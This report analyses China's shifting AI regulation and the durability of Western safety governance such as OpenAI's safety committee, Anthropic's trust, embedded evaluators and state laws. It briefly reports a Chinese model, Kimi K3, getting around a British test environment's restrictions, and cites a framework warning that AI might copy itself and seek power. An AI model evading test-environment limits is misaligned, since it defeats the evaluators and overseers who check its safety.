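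From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had mainly policed online content, became the dominant regulator. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, made companies register their algorithms and led platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. From January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes, required labels on AI-generated content. Some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. Over the same period, regulators fined the internet company Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped its affiliate Ant Group from selling shares to the public.

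China then suffered several setbacks in 2022. In October, the United States restricted exports of the chips used to train large models. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's economy grew by only 3.1% that year. The chip controls did modest harm at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. But officials in Beijing could not have known that in late 2022 and had to act on their fears.

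The Carnegie Endowment explains all four periods with two factors. In its account, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when both are weak. This fits 2020 to 2023 well, since the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition at the time. It fits the first period less well. The economy was growing at about 6.5% a year after 2017, yet the rules were loose, so confidence in Chinese technology seems to predict policy better than growth does. With only four periods, it is also fairly easy to find two factors that fit them afterwards.

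### The generative AI rules of 2023

The best-documented change took place between 11 April 2023, when the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, and 13 July, when the final version appeared.

| | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other agencies |
| Accurate training data | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take steps to improve it |
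| AI not offered to the public in China | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Checking users' real identities | Required | Requirement removed |
| Building profiles of users | Restricted | Restriction removed |

The law firm Cooley (2023) noted the last two changes, while the law firm Slaughter and May pointed to the exemption and to a new promise to attach "equal importance to development and security". The July text was looser than the draft but stricter than what came before, since China had no specific rules for generative AI until then. The Carnegie Endowment still considers the final version and its technical standards highly burdensome. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

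Experts and companies pushed for the changes. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, and the final text reflects many of them. Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers in China, also say the final version was substantially revised after public feedback.

The balance between agencies had shifted too. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final rules, after the CAC. In China, the order of signatures reflects an agency's influence and affects its budget and its officials' careers. The NDRC also began to push for reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy.

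None of this shows that experts or the NDRC changed the leadership's mind. Technology companies also had strong reasons to resist the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, but they had little success. Their arguments probably worked in 2023 because the leadership already wanted growth. The speed of the revision also suggests this. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls three months unusually quick, and seven agencies seldom agree that fast without encouragement from above.

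### The comprehensive law that kept receding

China still has no general AI law. In May 2023 the State Council listed a draft among its legislative priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but the government postponed the plan and amended existing rules piece by piece. The reasons were probably the same as for the looser July text, since a broad new law would have made companies more uncertain just when officials wanted them to catch up.

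The government returned to the idea of an AI law in 2026. In March the justice minister said that it would speed up its study of AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) promised to accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" law. The NDRC's role suggests that the law will not simply tighten control again. The official also spoke of laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, which developers would welcome, alongside safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The State Council's 2023 plan led to no AI law for three years, so the official's promise is weak evidence that one is close.

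### From controlling content to keeping control of AI

Before 2023, "AI safety" in China mostly meant control over what people could read and watch. Senior academics with close ties to the government then began to warn of catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control. In July 2024, a major meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Two months later, a framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

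Sixteen Chinese AI developers, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that were much like those developers had made in Seoul that May. They signed a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so that model's success cannot have prompted the commitments. A new chief executive at any one company also cannot explain why sixteen signed together. A better explanation is the example set in Seoul, together with encouragement from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps run the industry alliance behind the commitments.

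The release of R1 changed how the state treated DeepSeek. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly handed over their passports. DeepSeek's founder still ran the company, but his model had become a national asset. In March 2025, regulators also adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content from that September, though they had published a draft before R1's release.

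At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation on both development and safety. The premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there. The plan continued an initiative that China had launched in October 2023, and China could hardly have written it in response to Donald Trump's plan, which was published only three days earlier. DeepSeek's success probably helped, because it gave China a leading model that other countries could download and use. In November 2026, the legislature ratified an agreement to establish the organisation, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

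A second version of the CAC's safety framework, in September 2025, added the principle of "preventing loss of control" and warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. More practical measures followed in 2026:

- In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.
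- In July the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models, covering problems such as data leaks, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.
- Later that month the NDRC promised to strengthen monitoring, warnings and emergency responses for AI risks (IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026)).
- Regulators enforced the labelling rules more strictly (China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026)). They punished apps including the video editor Jianying, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

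More capable AI is the most likely cause of the May guidelines on agents, which would have made little sense when most people used AI only to answer questions. Both Chinese and American models have given further cause for concern since then. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and a model from OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. But Beijing's concern has limits. A Chinese state newspaper dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic.

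### Did officials below Xi make the difference?

Zhuang Rongwen has headed the CAC since 2018. He was in charge when it wrote the strict rules of 2022, when it accepted looser ones in 2023, and when it began to warn about loss of control. A change of director therefore cannot explain any of these changes. The science ministry also lost its leading role to the CAC without a change of minister.

New leaders and new policy coincided most closely in 2023. Li Qiang became premier that March, and the NDRC got a new chairman. On 12 July, the day before the final rules on generative AI appeared, Li publicly backed the big internet companies, in what the newsletter Pekingnology called a "boost shot". He quite possibly helped to soften the rules. However, the Party's annual economic meeting had already promised in December 2022 to support these companies, and Xi had chosen Li as premier. The timing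 is at least as consistent with Li carrying out a change of policy as with him starting it.

The industry ministry's leadership has changed more recently. Li Lecheng took charge in February 2025 and left to run Anhui province in September 2026 (凤凰网's *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026)). That month the ministry also gained a new vice-minister, Yu Xiaohui, and the CAC a new deputy director, Zhang Yongjun (Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026)). The science ministry had lost a vice-minister in June (Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026)). The guidelines on agents came out after Li Lecheng had been in office for over a year, but before the other changes.

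| Shift | Best-supported cause | New officials shortly before? |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | A wish to catch up with the United States | None who explain it |
| Algorithm and deep-synthesis rules, 2022–23 | Fear of losing control of information; confidence in Chinese AI | No change at the head of the CAC |
| Looser generative AI rules, July 2023 | ChatGPT, a weak economy and chip controls | Yes, the premier and the NDRC's chairman |
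| Developers' commitments, December 2024 | The example of Seoul | None who explain them |
| Global action plan, July 2025 | Ambitions abroad, helped by DeepSeek | None who explain it |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | More capable AI | None who explain them |

Yu's promotion to vice minister of industry and information technology could still matter. He previously headed CAICT, the think tank involved in the developers' commitments (人民邮电报, *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长*, 2026). If the ministry makes such commitments compulsory over the next few years, his promotion will be an obvious explanation, but it may itself be a result of the leadership's growing interest in safety.

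### Does Xi steer policy or ratify it?

One view is that China's AI policy depends entirely on Xi. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan says he has often heard people in Washington argue that China's rules don't matter because Xi and the Party can ignore them. The best evidence for Xi's personal influence is the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. It coincided with his campaign against inequality and a wider drive for political control before the Party's centenary in 2021, and regulators are very unlikely to have halted Ant's enormous share sale without approval from the top. With the economy just as strong, a leader less concerned with control might have left the companies alone.

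Sheehan's own research, however, suggests that China's AI rules have many sources besides Xi. He traces each requirement in a finished regulation back through what he calls a policy funnel, in which Party ideology, foreign debates, scholars and companies shape an idea before an agency makes it a rule. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that face-swapping apps, investigative journalists and companies' own ideas had all influenced the rules. Xi probably did not personally draft a user's right to switch off recommendations.

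Concern about loss of control also seems to have started below Xi. Academics raised it first, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's framework spelled it out in September 2024. Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI in April 2025 and said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". But the Central Committee had called for AI safety supervision two months before the framework, in a document whose drafting Xi led. Perhaps academics persuaded him privately and he then set the agencies to work.

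Chinese officials credit Xi whether or not an idea was his, so their tributes don't help explain why policy changed. Zhuang's article *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026) treats a speech Xi gave in November 2025 as the basic guide to governing the internet, and describes how oversight has spread from online information to large models and agents. Zhuang's *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (2026) gives similar credit to Xi's July speech. But the CAC had been writing about AI escaping human control for more than a year before the first of these speeches.

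Xi and the few people around him seem to decide how much control to give up for growth, while agencies, scholars and companies supply most of the content of policy and can soften it when the leadership wants growth. This division of labour fits the evidence and would explain why expert advice counted for much more in 2023 than in 2021. Xi's influence could therefore be very large even though nothing about his position changed. It could also be smaller than it looks, if any Party leader would have loosened the rules after ChatGPT and a year of weak growth.

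### What outsiders cannot know

The Party does not publish minutes of the meetings where its leaders settle such questions, so outsiders can compare the April and July texts of 2023 but can't see which agency demanded each change, what the CAC got in return, or whether Xi read either version. They rely on clues such as the order of signatures, which even specialists misread. Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought a government reorganisation might raise the science ministry's profile, but the NDRC gained influence instead. Two years later, Carnegie's summary of the current period listed the key agencies as "TBD".

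China also has no equivalent of Kamala Harris or Emmett Shear, someone who might have held the top post and whose different views are on record. Senior officials do not criticise Xi's AI policy in public, so nobody can tell which of them would have regulated AI differently. The reasons for appointments are also unclear, because Xinhua's notices of the September changes list only names and posts. Li Lecheng's move to Anhui could have been a reward, a rebuke or a routine transfer unrelated to AI.

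## Which safety commitments outlast the leaders who made them?

Outsiders can rarely tell who agreed to a Chinese policy, so they can't say what it would take to undo it. Western companies and governments put more of this in writing, so for most kinds of safety commitment, outsiders can find out whose agreement a new leader would need to drop it, roughly how long that would take, and what the leader would lose by doing so. The table starts with the commitments that are easiest to undo.

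| Commitment | Who can undo it | How quickly | Cost of undoing it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The chief executive | A day | Bad publicity | Google dropped its list of banned uses after almost seven years; OpenAI never delivered its 20% of compute |
| Agency practice | A minister or agency head | Days, with no announcement | Very little | American testing survived several changes of director, but the published reports stopped |
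| Executive order | The president | A day | Little, after an election | Biden's main AI order lasted under 15 months; Trump's first-term orders survived Biden |
| Safety framework | The chief executive, usually with the board | Weeks | Criticism, and a published explanation under California law | The leading developers have kept theirs, but most have loosened parts |
| Contract with an outside evaluator | Either side, when the terms allow | Probably months | The evaluator can tell the public | Too new to have one |
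| Board committee or trust | OpenAI's nonprofit board; a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders | Weeks or months | Trouble with attorneys general, or a fight among shareholders | No known case of overruling a chief executive on a release |
| Statute | A legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Months or years | Enough votes to pass a new law | The EU needed 250 days to delay part of the AI Act |

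How long a commitment lasts also depends on whether anyone wants to end it. An agency head can stop a practice with an email, yet the American centre's testing outlived Biden's order because nobody with the power to end it had a strong reason to. The number of people who must agree to end a commitment matters most when the commitment conflicts with something a leader wants.

Rost compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American system for approving medical devices, and judged developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to strengthen their commitments by giving powers to people the chief executive does not appoint.

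### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as its shareholders' interests. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but appoints all its directors. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but gave up that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities in their states.

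Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists promises that the attorneys general obtained about the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

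These powers fill a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the release decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. If Sam Altman approved a model that met every threshold in the framework, the committee could still stop the launch without first dismissing him.

The promises also bind Altman's successors. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes and that neither side could end the agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the business's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a plan at the nonprofit's expense.

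The memorandum's commitments could still weaken or lapse in several ways. The nonprofit controls the business only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The attorney general would get advance notice but has no explicit veto. The nonprofit can also change the committee's authority after giving notice. And both attorneys general are elected, so a change of attorney general may affect how strictly a state enforces the agreement.

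A more immediate weakness is that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two directors served only the nonprofit. Kolter was the first. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, was appointed as the second in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

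There is no public record of the committee stopping anything. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. OpenAI has since withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. The committee may still have had some influence, since a chief executive who expects a refusal may not ask for approval, but outsiders can't tell a committee that deters bad launches from one that approves everything.

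### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has a larger power than OpenAI's committee, but it is further from daily decisions. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the board can replace the chief executive, but the trustees cannot block a model's release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose power over the board was to grow in stages.

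Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that one of the trust's five seats was empty in October 2026. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

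The trust has already let its majority on the board lapse for a while. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. For at least four months, Amodei and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's side of the board without anyone having changed a rule.

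*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, to protect against trustees who misuse their power. The required majority grows over time. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focused on this rule because a trust is a weak check on shareholders who can easily rewrite it. According to loops, the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders could amend the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's investor prospectus, published that month, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

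The founders' power comes from another special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep the same say. If no majority of the seven founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

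The trust's share has no expiry date, so Anthropic's rules will probably constrain Amodei's successors more than him. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats coming up each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly. The founders' views may still influence the trust after their share is gone, because they helped choose the first trustees, and trustees elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

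It is also unclear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. But Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A board or trust can act only on what it knows, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors did not trust what management told them. Outside evaluators could give directors a second source of information. Amodei and Altman both promised evaluators access in September 2026, and their companies began to provide it that autumn.

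Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities and risks, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

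A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

None of these organisations can stop a release; Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop." A new chief executive who disliked the arrangement could narrow the access or let it end. But METR could then tell the public that it had lost access, whereas outsiders may not notice when a company quietly drops an internal test. METR also works at both companies, so it could notice if one became much less careful than the other.

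The right to redact may prove to be the weak point, as Liam Byrne's complaint about Anthropic's redactions suggests. Redacting only a dangerous technical detail is easy to defend, but readers can't tell whether that is all that was removed.

Bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and only later became compulsory. They expect AI oversight to progress similarly, from published decisions to contracts that let an outsider stop a system, and then to laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have contracts, but these don't let an outsider stop a system.

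### How many developers have a check on the chief executive?

Most developers have gone less far than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of the 12 companies that had written one, as they promised at the Seoul summit. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") earned more than a loose one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

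Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap was largest in governance, where the best existing practices combined would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

| Check on management | Highest scores | Other developers |
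|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| An oversight body besides the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Outside audit or review | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75% | Commitments often optional or limited to security |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All 12 at 0% |

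The last row shows that a promise not to veto reports was new, which makes Anthropic's later agreement with METR more significant. Anthropic's 75% for outside review was for checks on whether it had followed its procedures, not on whether they worked.

The study also covered two companies that revised their frameworks while it was under way. In its February 2025 draft, xAI wrote that it "would" take steps such as immediately notifying law enforcement of some threats, but by August it had changed "would" to "may". The draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. xAI's model Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final version no longer contained them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review its decisions, and it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Elon Musk led xAI and Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind before and after the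 revisions, so a company can weaken its framework without changing leaders.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well while breaking detailed promises, and a careful company that publishes little would score badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic and Meta have replaced the policies the researchers read.

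### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties for the largest developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
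| Notable feature | Protects whistleblowers | Developers must register with the state | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

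A chief executive who thinks these legal requirements are a waste of time must still comply with them, but the laws mostly let each company decide what its framework promises. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, a new chief executive might want to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, even though the company has promised to delay any such model. The company could be fined for releasing it while the promise is in place, but probably not if it first deleted the promise and explained why.

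This may encourage vagueness, since a company that promises little has little to violate. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

The fines are also very small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The laws probably have more effect by forcing companies to disclose information, because directors, investors, journalists and other states can all use an incident report. Illinois's audits could matter most, since the company does not write them. Congress could override all three laws, but has so far refused to do so.

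### Should one leader be able to bind the next?

People who make a commitment often know that they or their successors will be tempted to break it. A developer that has promised to delay any dangerous model is most likely to break that promise when it has built one and a rival is about to launch another. Deciding in advance, before anyone knows how much a delay would cost, may lead to a better decision. A lasting promise may also persuade a rival to relax, as in the theoretical model of a two-team race.

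The case against making safety rules permanent is that the people who write them know less than the people who later have to follow them. Anthropic's first policy assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model was dangerous, but they did not. Biden's order identified risky models by the computing power used to train them, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable without more training. If these rules had been permanent, later leaders would have had to enforce them or find a way around them. A bad safety rule can do harm, for instance by keeping staff busy with outdated tests while a new danger goes unexamined.

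This objection is much stronger against fixed thresholds than against rules about who must agree to a change. OpenAI's memorandum with California preserves a committee that can decide later which models are too dangerous, instead of listing them in advance, and it requires notice before anyone weakens the nonprofit's control. SB 53 similarly lets a company change its commitments, but not in secret. Anthropic's rising supermajority is also a sensible compromise, because it made the trust easier to correct while the trust was an experiment and harder to remove as the company's models became more powerful. Such rules can still protect bad decisions if the wrong people have the veto, and trustees who choose their own successors are difficult to replace.

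A formal power may still fail when someone uses it, as the OpenAI board's did in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact." By that standard, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust both remain unproven.

OpenAI's safety committee has a better chance of enforcing its decisions than the old board had. Employees are less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed model than over a dismissed chief executive, and a rival could not hire away the whole staff over one late launch. Kolter, who chairs the committee, also has a right to information that the directors in 2023 felt they lacked. Anthropic's trust, however, would have to act much as OpenAI's old board did, by appointing new directors, who might then replace Amodei. If the staff sided with him, the trustees could lose control of the company even if they won every vote.

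A committee could practise by stopping a minor release, with outside observers present, to find out whether engineers obey the order, how long it takes and who tries to get around it. The chipmaker Nvidia already promises regular safety drills in its framework. A drill would not reproduce the pressure of a launch worth billions, but it might reveal practical problems, such as staff not knowing whom to call.

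### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI is preparing to sell its own. A listing does not automatically give investors control. Anthropic's public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, however many shares they buy, and the trust still elects most of the board. This protects the company's safety commitments from impatient investors, but it also protects the founders if they want to weaken those commitments. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" like Anthropic from some of its usual requirements, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

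The share price may have more influence than the votes. Reuters, in the article KSL carried, reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, investors would lose $15 billion, which is 15,000 times the maximum fine under SB 53. Many employees also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want their chief executive back. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that some investors might value the company less because it must balance their interests against humanity's.

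A stock market listing should make it harder for a company to quietly break its public pledges and safety framework, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Listing may also make companies promise less, because lawyers tend to remove any promise that might be used as evidence against them. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

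Evaluators will find it harder to work with a listed company. A METR report that a model is unsafe could move the share price, which gives the company a stronger reason to ask for redactions or delays, and METR's staff may know things that the market doesn't. A strict disclosure rule could help evaluators, though, if it forced the company to reveal a serious finding it would rather keep private.

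If OpenAI listed its shares, the market would price the nonprofit's 26% stake every day. The nonprofit could sell some of its ordinary shares to pay for charitable work and keep the special shares that let it appoint directors. But its board would then be responsible for a stake that might lose value whenever its own safety committee stopped a launch. New investors might also press the nonprofit to give up the special shares, and California's attorney general would have 21 days' notice in which to object.
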